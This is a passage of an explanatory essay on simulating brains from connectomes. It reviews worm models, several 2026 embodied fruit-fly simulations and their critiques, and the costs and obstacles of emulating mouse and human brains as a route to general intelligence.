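Recording a few neurons can solve much of the problem. In the loop above, someone who recorded only A would see its activity either fall from 1 to 0.64 or rise to 1.44, and would then know whether B's activity was going to die out too. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same on a larger scale. When they also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the neurons they hadn't recorded came to match as well. According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, the number of recordings needed depends on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not on the number of neurons. Their theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative to record. The method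 still needs the connectome, because without it the recorded neurons don't determine the activity of the others.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a large brain, since nobody can record all of one. But the student network had the teacher's exact connections, while a student network modelled on the worm would have a map without neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) starts to fill this gap by mapping which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor so far.

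### Whether the worm is an unusually hard case

The worm is arguably a poor test of whether larger brains can be simulated, because most of its neurons don't spike. A model of a spiking neuron only has to predict when the neuron fires. In the worm, small differences in voltage can pass from one neuron to the next, so small errors in a model of the worm can spread the same way. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues, in which every neuron spikes, made mostly correct predictions.

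But the two results are not really comparable. Shiu and colleagues checked mainly yes-or-no predictions about feeding and grooming, which involve fairly short paths from the senses to the muscles. Randi and colleagues tested most of the pairs in the worm's head and compared the sizes of the responses. The fly model might do badly on a test like that, but nobody can run one yet. Haspel and colleagues say that researchers can't record all of a fly's neurons and identify each one, or stimulate each type in turn while recording the whole brain.

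The fly's visual system is also evidence against the reply. Many of its neurons don't spike either, yet the trained models of Lappalainen and colleagues predicted much of their activity. Neurons that don't spike can therefore still be modelled if there is another way to find out how they behave.

The worm may be unusual in its use of neuropeptides. They spread by diffusion, which is quick across an animal a millimetre long. Randi and colleagues suggest that in a mammal's much larger brain they might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of it. If so, neuropeptides would pose less of a difficulty in a larger brain, but unknown gains and strengths would be just as serious a problem there.

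### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues think the worm's slow signals are an advantage, because a microscope doesn't have to be very fast to follow them. They propose to measure the input-output function of every neuron, a rule that predicts the neuron's activity from the recent activity of all the cells that influence it. Engineers simulate a computer chip in a similar way, by combining a list of its transistors with a description of how each responds. The rule would automatically include the effects of neuropeptides and electrical synapses, because the researchers would measure what one neuron does to another by any route.

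Haspel and colleagues propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of responding to light, so most worms would have one to three such neurons. A machine would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope, flash a light over all of them and image every neuron about ten times a second. Software would then identify the neurons and combine the results from different worms. One set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 neuron pairs.

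The researchers estimate that the project needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. This is 250 hours (the paper mistakenly gives it as 250 days), which seems manageable, but the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from models much simpler than a real nervous system. Some neurons may respond to a combination of inputs in ways that nobody could predict by testing each input separately. The worm has about 4.5 million possible groups of three neurons, and the researchers would have to infer the effects of most of them.

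The finished model would have to control a simulated body and reproduce the worm's basic behaviours, such as crawling, feeding, laying eggs and mating, including how these vary between worms. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning because it takes too long to capture in recordings of a few minutes. Even a model that met all these requirements would therefore lack the ability to learn, which Sutton regards as the core of intelligence.

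Researchers have made some progress since the proposal. Randi's atlas contains at most 75 hours of recording, nearly a third of the estimated total, but it covers only the head, and the researchers stimulated neurons one at a time. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no large set of recordings yet covered at least 90% of the worm's neurons. One of the best collections followed about 150 head neurons in about 60 freely moving worms, for around 1,000 minutes in total.

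Modellers have also begun to use these data. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks on them, without using the wiring or simulating a body. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, presents a more biologically based model of a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's measurements, which were not available when OpenWorm began.

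## Putting a simulated fly brain in a simulated body

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has no body, so researchers have to choose which sensory neurons to stimulate and then read a motor neuron's response. In a living fly, every movement changes what the fly senses next. An embodied simulation reproduces this feedback loop by connecting a simulated nervous system to a simulated body.

Four groups described such simulations in 2026, and each produced a fly that walks around. Besides the connectome, each simulation needs software to turn events in the simulated world into activity in sensory neurons, and to turn the activity of other neurons into leg movements. If researchers write or train that software to control enough of the walking, the fly may walk well whatever the brain model does. To judge these simulations, we therefore need to know which part produces the behaviour.

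### Eon's fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean off simulated dust, then carries on and eats. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling it "a real uploaded animal". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, which Shiu and colleagues had already published, but not for the new part, the connection to the body.

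The company explained the fly a few days later in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is the model of Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu himself was on the team. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact between objects. The simulation repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

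1. The software converts events into activity in particular sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The software reads a few output neurons. Two descending neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
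4. Separate controllers convert these readings into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The walking comes from the controllers in the last step. Their developers had trained them to imitate real flies, so they can produce coordinated walking without any brain model. The brain model influences when the fly walks, how fast and in which direction, but it never sets joint angles. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This simplification is reasonable, but it means that smooth walking is evidence about the controllers rather than the brain model.

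The connectome probably does link dust to grooming and sugar to feeding. However, Shiu and colleagues had already found both links in the model without a body and tested them against live flies, so adding the body made the links visible but did little to confirm them.

Eon Systems is open about most of these limits. Its team set by hand how strongly a taste activates the taste neurons and how much a descending neuron affects turning. The fly also has a visual system, taken from Lappalainen and colleagues' model, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The team had not yet connected the escape response to the body. The simulated fly can't learn, and its hunger never changes. The company adds that its results do not prove that a brain's structure is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour, a much weaker position than claiming to have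 uploaded an animal.

### Whether the body hid the brain's mistakes

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that Eon's body model could hide almost any fault in the brain model, because a controller trained to produce good steps will produce them even when the brain's signals are noisy or badly timed. The foundation promotes research on whole-brain emulation, so it does not object to the goal in general. The article suggests that a random number generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could appear to behave like a fly in the same body. The surroundings may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

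This is convincing for the walking but less so for the order of events. A random signal would not reliably stop the fly when dust had built up and start it eating when it reached food. Nobody outside the company could check this, because Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body.

The foundation also points out that the video shows two brain models. The glowing neurons beside the fly belong to the visual model, while the model of Shiu and colleagues triggers the behaviour. The neurons that viewers see light up as the fly walks therefore have almost no effect on the fly's behaviour.

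Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the question of how the brain could control a body when Eon had not modelled the nerve cord. The trained controllers take the place of the nerve cord. techyes' *fly brain computer upload* reports criticism that two scientists gave to The Verge, a technology news site. Alexander Bates, a neuroscientist, wanted Eon to compare the fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. He noted that the company had not explained its figure of 91% and that "the fly does not fly". The figure probably comes from the tests by Shiu and colleagues, in which 91% of the predictions held, but those tests involved no simulated body.

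Aran Nayebi, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it had the connections between neurons but not the neurotransmitters or the connection strengths. This is slightly unfair because the brain model includes estimates of both, though they are rough. A demonstration in which the body corrects the brain's mistakes can't show whether those estimates are good enough.

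### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tried something close to what the Carboncopies Foundation had imagined. They connected a fly's body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a legless worm. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

The researchers took the strengths of the worm's connections from its connectome and did not train them. The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the position and movement of its legs and trunk. The researchers connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. They then trained an artificial network, called a decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward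 the more closely the legs' movements matched recordings of real flies.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between legs. Brunton and colleagues call this result biologically meaningless, because a worm's neurons have nothing to do with a fly's walking. The decoder had learned to produce the steps from whatever signals it received. Those signals were rhythmic only because the stepping legs were driving the worm's sensory neurons.

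They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's. This is likely, but they didn't test it. In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer asked them to repeat the experiment with a random network and a shuffled connectome. Another noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have given the decoder a useful rhythm. A third suspected that the method would work less well for non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

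These objections matter for working out what the worm's wiring contributed, but they don't affect the main conclusion. One fly that walks realistically with the wrong brain shows that realistic walking can't confirm a brain model.

Eon's fly was less arbitrary than this one because Eon's team read neurons known to affect turning, grooming or feeding in live flies, and did not train a decoder on the activity of the whole brain. But in both cases, the realistic steps came from a component that researchers had trained to imitate flies. The third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. One way is to replace the brain with a scrambled version and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

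### Training a controller that has the fly's wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They were more interested in whether the wiring of a fly's brain is a good design for an artificial network than in simulating the brain. Their network has one unit for each neuron in FlyWire, and each unit holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage.

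At every moment, a trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements from the body and eyes into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons. Each neuron then adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses and by whether they excite or inhibit. Training does not change this wiring. A small trained network, shared by all the neurons, calculates each neuron's new state from this sum and a set of trained numbers specific to that neuron. A trained decoder then turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands to the body.

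The researchers first trained the network to imitate an existing controller that could walk, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It learned to walk, turn and fly. They trained several comparison networks in the same way, including a rewired control. The table shows how many degrees the fly's body strayed from the intended direction.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning 229° a second | Turning 401° a second |
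|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly's wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired control, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Completely random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |

The fly's wiring did best in every condition. Jin and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first row and the rewired control, in which the lead grows to 5.3 degrees in the sharpest turn. But the first network included the strength and sign of each connection, and the rewired one did not. The second row, where all connections are equal, is a fairer comparison, and its lead in the sharpest turn is only 2.6 degrees. A rewired network that kept the synapse counts would have shown how much of the rest of the 5.3-degree lead comes from the counts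 being attached to the right connections.

The ordinary network, which is not based on the fly's wiring, came within two degrees of the best network when walking straight and beat the rewired control in three of the four conditions. The fly's wiring is therefore helpful but far from essential. The connectome-shaped network also needs more memory and computes each step more slowly than an ordinary one.

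We can learn little from this result about how a real fly walks. FlyWire lacks the nerve cord, which coordinates the legs in a living fly, so the trained decoder has to do that job. The researchers also treated glutamate as excitatory, a change that had made the predictions of Shiu's untrained model noticeably worse. Jin's network still produced good walking, presumably because training could compensate for the wrong signs. A trained network's success is weak evidence that its biological details are right if it can succeed with some of them wrong.

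### An untrained brain and nerve cord

In a preprint from October 2026, Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training anything. As in their feeding tests, they ran Shiu and colleagues' model unchanged on the BANC connectome, which includes the nerve cord.

Fixed, hand-written rules connect the network to the NeuroMechFly body. Every 50 milliseconds, the software compares the smell on the two sides of the head and makes the odour-sensing neurons fire faster on the side where the smell is stronger. Dark areas in the upper part of the fly's view activate neurons that detect approaching objects. The activity of each leg's motor neurons determines the size of that leg's steps, and the body's own controller sets their rhythm.

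The researchers tested 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. The flies had the same wiring but received different random inputs. Each fly had 20 seconds per arena.

| What controlled the fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired control | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |
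| Program that heads straight for the nearest source and stops at walls | 29.00 |

The flies with the measured wiring reached 95% of the sources, and those with the rewired control reached 18%. The worst fly with the measured wiring reached 27 sources, while the best rewired one reached 11. Both groups had the same body, rules and smells, so the wiring must have caused the difference. Neither Eon nor Brunton and colleagues had made a comparison that could show this.

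In another experiment, Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands that went to the legs during a successful run. They then replayed these commands in flies that started facing 30 degrees to one side, and ignored the network's output. These flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle but could respond to what they sensed. The fly therefore relies on what it senses rather than on a fixed path. This test can't support the connectome in particular, because any controller that steers by smell would also fail if its commands were replayed from a different starting angle.

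### The rule that steers the fly

The results look less impressive once we know how the fly turns. Besides the leg motor neurons, the software reads 104 output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. Earlier experiments suggest that 75 of these neurons encourage a fly to approach a smell and 25 encourage it to avoid one. The software subtracts the activity of the second group from that of the first and divides the result by a constant. Minnick and colleagues call this number the valence. When it is positive, the fly's steps on the side with the stronger smell become shorter, which turns the fly towards the smell:

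step size = normal size × (1 − 0.8 × *e* × valence), but at least 0.3 × normal size

When the valence is negative, the steps on the other side become shorter and the fly turns away. The number *e* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the smell is stronger on one side. It is already close to 1 when the two sides differ by 0.4%. The software calculates *e* from the smell in the arena, without using any simulated neurons.

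With the measured wiring, the valence is about 1.41. If *e* is 1, the formula gives a number below the minimum, so the steps on that side shrink to the minimum, 0.3 of their normal size, and the fly turns sharply. With the rewired control, the valence is 0.11 and the steps become only 9% shorter. Without the mushroom body, the valence is zero and the fly ignores the smell. The connectome therefore determines only whether the fly approaches and how strongly, while the hand-written rule determines which way it turns.

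Minnick and colleagues tested this by setting the valence to a fixed number in an arena with three sources. With the valence at 1.44, flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources, and rewired flies reached an average of 2.55. Flies with the measured wiring reached none when the researchers set the valence to zero. In this task, a constant valence can replace the mushroom body.

With the measured wiring, the valence depends little on the smell. Outside the body, the mushroom body's output neurons fired about 2,400 times per presentation whatever the odour, because most of the mushroom body's cells were active all the time. The measured wiring does pass activity from the nose to the mushroom body, which the rewired control fails to do. In a recorded run, 77% of the mushroom body's neurons were active with the measured wiring and 2% with the rewired control. This is a real effect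 of the wiring, but it is much less than finding a way round walls to food. Minnick and colleagues say that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

Better evidence about steering comes from runs with all the turning rules switched off and one descending neuron stimulated at a time. Stimulating DNa01 or DNa02 on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side. In the simulation, stimulating the left DNa01 for two seconds turned the fly 116 degrees to the left, and stimulating the right one turned it 150 degrees to the right. In rewired networks, the fly turned left whichever side was stimulated. So the wiring alone can produce the correct turn, at least for this neuron. Stimulating DNa02 had no clear effect in the same conditions.

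Even DNa01 steered the fly correctly only when the odour-sensing neurons were active. When they were silent, stimulating the left DNa01 turned the fly 219 degrees to the right. In a walking fly, DNa01 neurons steer by reducing the activity of the motor neurons on their own side. They can't do that in a network where the motor neurons are already silent, so they increase the activity instead, and the fly turns the wrong way.

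### Fifteen known pathways

The same problem affects the tests that Minnick and colleagues ran without a body, in which seven of 15 known pathways passed. Five of the seven involve taste, escape from approaching objects and grooming. The other two are for DNa02 and for PFL3, a group of neurons that also helps with steering. These passed because stimulating them on one side increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side. But in the simulated body, more activity means larger steps on that side, which would turn the fly away from it, the wrong direction.

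Without the rewired control, one of the failures could easily have counted as a success. LC10a is a type of visual neuron that male flies use to follow females. When the researchers stimulated it, the signal reached the leg motor neurons in both the original network and the rewired one. The signal therefore didn't depend on the measured connections, so the researchers counted the pathway as a failure.

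The successes and failures suggest that whether a signal gets through depends on the share of the target's incoming synapses that the pathway provides. Pathways that provided at least 2% could make the target fire if the researchers stimulated them strongly enough, but those that provided 0.03% or less could not. The 2% figure depends on the strength the model gives each synapse, so it may differ in a living fly.

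### Learning to avoid a smell

To let the simulated fly learn, Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a Kenyon cell, one of the cells that represent smells, is active at the same time as a punishment signal. Real flies learn to avoid smells by weakening the same kind of synapse. The researchers supplied the punishment signal themselves, whereas in a living fly it comes from neurons that release dopamine.

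After six training sessions of six seconds each, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had reached the source before training, and none did afterwards. They turned away and typically came no closer than 20 millimetres.

The researchers also trained flies with the punishment signal and no smell, and none of those flies reached the source either. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the flies had learned to avoid the smell. Most of the Kenyon cells fired unrealistically, with or without a smell, so the punishment weakened their synapses in either case.

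Minnick and colleagues traced the excess activity to a loop in the antennal lobe, the first part of the brain to process smells. Some neurons there release acetylcholine and excite the cells that send odour signals onwards, and those cells excite them in return. In real flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger overall. The model leaves out the electrical synapses and treats every chemical synapse as having full strength, so once the loop becomes active, it sustains itself.

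The researchers reduced the strength of these neurons' output in stages. An odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells at full strength, 43% at half strength, 15% at a quarter and 6.1% at 0.15. They chose 0.15 because it was the largest value they tried that met a rule they had set in advance. The rule required 3 to 15% of Kenyon cells to respond, and allowed two different odours to share at most half of their most active cells. Correcting the neurotransmitter of the two cells that should restrain the response was not enough, because 42% of the Kenyon cells still responded.

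With this one change, the simulated flies learned the association. None of the 20 reached the source after training with the smell and the punishment together, but all 20 still did after the punishment alone. The correction is incomplete, though, because the software activates every odour-sensing neuron at once in the body, and 68% of the Kenyon cells still fired while the smell was present. The flies could learn because few of the cells fired when the smell was absent.

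The learned avoidance also depends on how the software reads the mushroom body. If it adds up the activity of all the output neurons instead of subtracting one group's from the other's, the valence can never become negative, and 19 or 20 of the 20 trained flies still reach the source. Subtracting is sensible because experiments on live flies support the division into approach and avoidance groups, but the choice came from those experiments and not from the connectome.

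### What a convincing test needs

Researchers should finalise the software that links the brain to the body before the test, and should not train it to produce the behaviour they want to explain. Otherwise it can learn to compensate for a wrong brain, as it did in the fly with a worm's nervous system. Fixed rules can also produce the behaviour largely on their own, which is the weakness of Minnick's steering rule. Researchers can check for this by replacing the brain's output with a constant or random signal. If the fly still reaches the food, its success depends mostly on the rules.

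Ideally, anatomy would determine these rules. Brunton and colleagues argue that each motor neuron in a model should drive the muscle it drives in the animal, and each sensor should feed the right sensory neuron. Researchers can't yet do this for the whole fly because they haven't identified many of its thousands of sensory and motor neurons. Body models also often lack detailed muscles and sense organs, according to Wang-Chen and Ramdya.

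A rewired control is necessary because a large network can do a lot without the right connections. The control has to match the original network in everything except the connections under test. Jin's control lacked the synapse strengths, which made the fly's wiring look better than it was. Minnick's control kept them, but the rewiring also stopped nearly all activity from reaching the mushroom body. It therefore can't show whether the detailed pattern of connections matters or only the amount of activity that gets through.

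Shuffling fewer connections can distinguish between these explanations. In one test without a body, Minnick and colleagues shuffled only the outgoing connections of the bitter-sensing neurons. Bitter taste then no longer suppressed the response to sugar, so the suppression depends on where those connections go. Similarly shuffling the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons could show whether the fly's preference for approaching a smell depends on the exact pattern of those connections.

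Even a model that passes these tests may work differently from a real fly, so its predictions must be checked in living flies. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding, but Eon, Brunton and Jin reported no new experiments on flies. Minnick and colleagues make three predictions that biologists could test. They expect a pathway to drive its target if it supplies a few percent of the target's synapses, but not if it supplies a hundredth of that. They expect DNa01 and DNa02 to steer a fly only when the neurons that control its legs are already active. They also predict that a fly whose Kenyon cells are active without any smell will come to avoid an odour after a punishment that was never paired with that odour. If real flies don't do this, the model's explanation of learning is wrong.

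## Whether simulating small brains leads to general intelligence

People who regard a simulated fly as a step towards AGI may be making either of two arguments. The first is that engineers who can copy a fly's brain will go on to copy a mouse's and then a person's, and a working copy of a person's brain would be a general intelligence. The copies would have to be accurate, but nobody would have to understand how they work. The second is that small brains contain design principles that AI developers could borrow. Developers would have to understand a principle to use it, but they could learn it from a rough model or without simulating a brain at all.

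### Copying larger and larger brains

The copying argument goes back to a roadmap for whole-brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. They proposed that emulating a brain would require detailed facts about its parts and rules for how each part affects the others, but no theory of how the brain thinks. They also distinguished an emulation, which works for the same reasons as the original, from a simulation that only produces the right outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

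The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can map a brain of any size down to its synapses.
2. They can measure or infer what the map leaves out, such as how each neuron responds to its inputs.
3. Computers can run the result.
4. Methods that work on a fly will also work on a mouse and a person.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows without any theory of what intelligence is. This is an advantage over Sutton's argument about squirrels, which depends on a disputed account of how animals learn. But the steps from one animal to the next are very large. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the nematode, the mouse's has 510 times as many as the fly's, and the human brain has 1,200 times as many as the mouse's. Even the smallest of these steps, from a map of the nematode to a map of the fly, took biologists almost 40 years.

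### Scanning and tracing a mammal's brain

Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for mapping each brain, as of 2025:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 500 mm³ | about 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Largest volume scanned in enough detail to show synapses | Whole brain | 1 mm³ | 1 mm³ |
| Neurons proofread | 139,255 | about 1,700 | 104 |
| Images of a whole brain at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

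The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and capture about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, allowing for downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of them could scan a mouse brain in four years. Elsewhere they suggest 40 to 50 microscopes would need five years, about three times as much microscope time, so these estimates are rough. At the same speed, scanning a human brain in four years would take nearly 48,000 microscopes. At half a million dollars each, the bottom of the price range they give, the microscopes alone would cost about $24 billion.

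Storage is less of a problem. The raw images of one human brain would fill about a seventh of the world's digital storage in 2025, but software can compress such images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace.

Tracing the neurons has so far cost much more than scanning them. Proofreading took about 20 minutes per neuron in the fly, but takes about 40 hours for the nearby branches of a single axon in the mouse's cortex. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 to 300 million for imaging and $7 to 21 billion for proofreading. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, describes the estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

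Schons now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, because of three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a polymer so light microscopes can show its synapses. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so software can match separated pieces of the same cell. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, which its developers estimate is 84 times the previous rate.

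At 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, they would cost $74 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume. The same calculation at the old rate gives about $6 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. So the fall in cost is believable if PATHFINDER works as well on a whole brain as it did in its developers' tests.

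The other methods also have to work on a much larger scale. Researchers have demonstrated the barcodes on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse brain, or one 50,000th of the whole. They deliver the barcodes with viruses, and the viruses that can reach the brain through the bloodstream currently enter only 5 to 20% of its cells.

Mapping a human brain would require costs to fall further. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae have cost about $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

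### Measuring what the scan leaves out

The worm research showed that a wiring diagram does not determine a brain's activity, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. In mice, the largest recordings follow up to a million neurons in the cortex, about 1.4% of the brain, at two images a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. The mouse also has to keep its head still. When mice move freely, microscopes can follow only about a thousand neurons. In people, researchers have recorded about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery.

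The number of neurons recorded at once has grown about 100-fold in 25 years, according to Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. If this continued, researchers could record every neuron in a mouse's brain in about 23 years. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect it to continue, because brain tissue scatters light and hides individual neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Better microscopes can't easily overcome this limit, and the team considers the barriers in the human brain insurmountable with current or near-future technology.

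They propose to avoid the problem by inferring how neurons behave from how they look. Researchers would learn the relationship in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. Some evidence suggests this could work. In 2021, Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in the mouse cortex and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results also suggest that researchers would not need to record every neuron. But the mouse brain uses a few hundred neuropeptides, and researchers have sensors for only a handful.

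A copy of a brain would also need the rules by which synapses change, and a scan of a dead brain can't show those directly. Researchers can't yet track how connections grow and disappear across even a small living brain. Without these rules, an emulated person might hold a sensible conversation but not remember it the next day. Such a system would not be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

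### Computers large enough for a human brain

Nobody knows how much computing power emulating a human brain would take, because nobody knows how much biological detail the emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the simplest models to 10³⁰ for the most detailed. A cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips can in theory reach about 10²⁰, which is more than enough for the simplest models but ten billion times too slow for the most detailed.

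Simulations that use simple model neurons have already reached the scale of the human brain. In 2023, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 AI chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each region has and how likely regions are to be connected, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person looking at pictures. The model is good evidence that a computer can handle that many neurons, but it doesn't contain a person's knowledge, because its individual connections weren't copied from anyone's brain.

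Memory may be a greater obstacle than processing speed. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,000 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but it has only 540 times as much memory. Even so, if simple models of neurons are good enough, computing power is the requirement that engineers are closest to meeting.

### Whether methods for small brains carry over

Much of the equipment and software used to map small brains can also be used on tissue from larger ones. Researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by the same general method as the fly's brain.

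Combining data from different animals is harder in mice and people than in worms and flies. Randi and colleagues could pool recordings from many worms because each neuron has a recognisable counterpart in every worm. Fly researchers can likewise test the same type of neuron in one fly after another. A mouse's wiring depends more on its experience, so measurements from one mouse can't simply fill the gaps in another's. The problem would be worse in people. An emulation built as a route to AGI would not have to copy a particular person, but its knowledge would still have to come from a consistent brain, because averaging the brains of an English speaker and a Japanese speaker would not produce a bilingual one.

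Attempts to share data between animals have had mixed results. One group first trained a model on two zebrafish larvae, but this did not improve its predictions of a third larva's brain activity. Another group trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice, then kept its core fixed and retrained only the input and output stages for each mouse. This predicted the animals' activity better than training a separate network for each one. Some of what a brain does is therefore similar enough between animals to transfer, at least in the visual cortex. Both models predict activity without reproducing the brain's wiring, so neither is evidence that measurements from one animal could be used to complete an emulation of another.

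### Eon's plan for a mouse

When Eon Systems announced its simulated fly in March 2026, it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) claims that the fly reached 91% "behavior accuracy" with only connections, synapse counts, signs and very simple neurons. The company concludes that the wiring captures most of what matters, so recordings may matter less than other researchers believe. But the 91% figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues' tests of feeding and grooming, which are weak evidence about the whole of a mouse's behaviour.

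Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* calls the date ambitious "to put it mildly", noting that researchers had recently spent nine years mapping one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual system. Researchers' published estimates also suggest a later date. Wellcome's figure of up to 17 years and Schons's figure of five cover only the map, not building a working emulation from it. Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years. He is unlikely to be hostile to the project, since he wrote the 2025 report with Philip Shiu, whom Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* lists as the company's senior scientist.

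### Whether AGI would come first

Even if brain emulation would eventually produce a general intelligence, AI developers may get there much sooner by other means. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, so its brain would be a natural project after the fly's, but there is no obvious market for copies of it. An AI company can sell each model and spend the money on the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The United States' main programme for mapping brain connections, launched in 2023, had a budget of $150 million over five years, while a single leading supercomputer costs about $600 million. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a smaller project to make brain-mapping technology available to more biologists.

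A mouse emulation would be easier to fund than a bee emulation, because drug companies could use it to test treatments. Zanichelli and colleagues think success with a mouse would probably attract massive investment in a human version. The lack of customers may therefore delay the early stages more than the later ones, but it doesn't affect whether emulation would work.

AI could also shorten the delay. PATHFINDER has already reduced the work that made a mouse connectome seem unaffordable, and more capable systems could help to design labels, microscopes and experiments. But AI progress would then be leading to brain emulation, rather than the reverse. An AI system able to do most of the research for a human emulation would be close to AGI. Eon implies a similar order of events in the title of its web page, where it promises to help people in a world that has superintelligence. Schons became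 interested in emulation because AI with thoughts and behaviour taken from human brains might share human values, but he writes that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast.

### Algorithms taken from the fly

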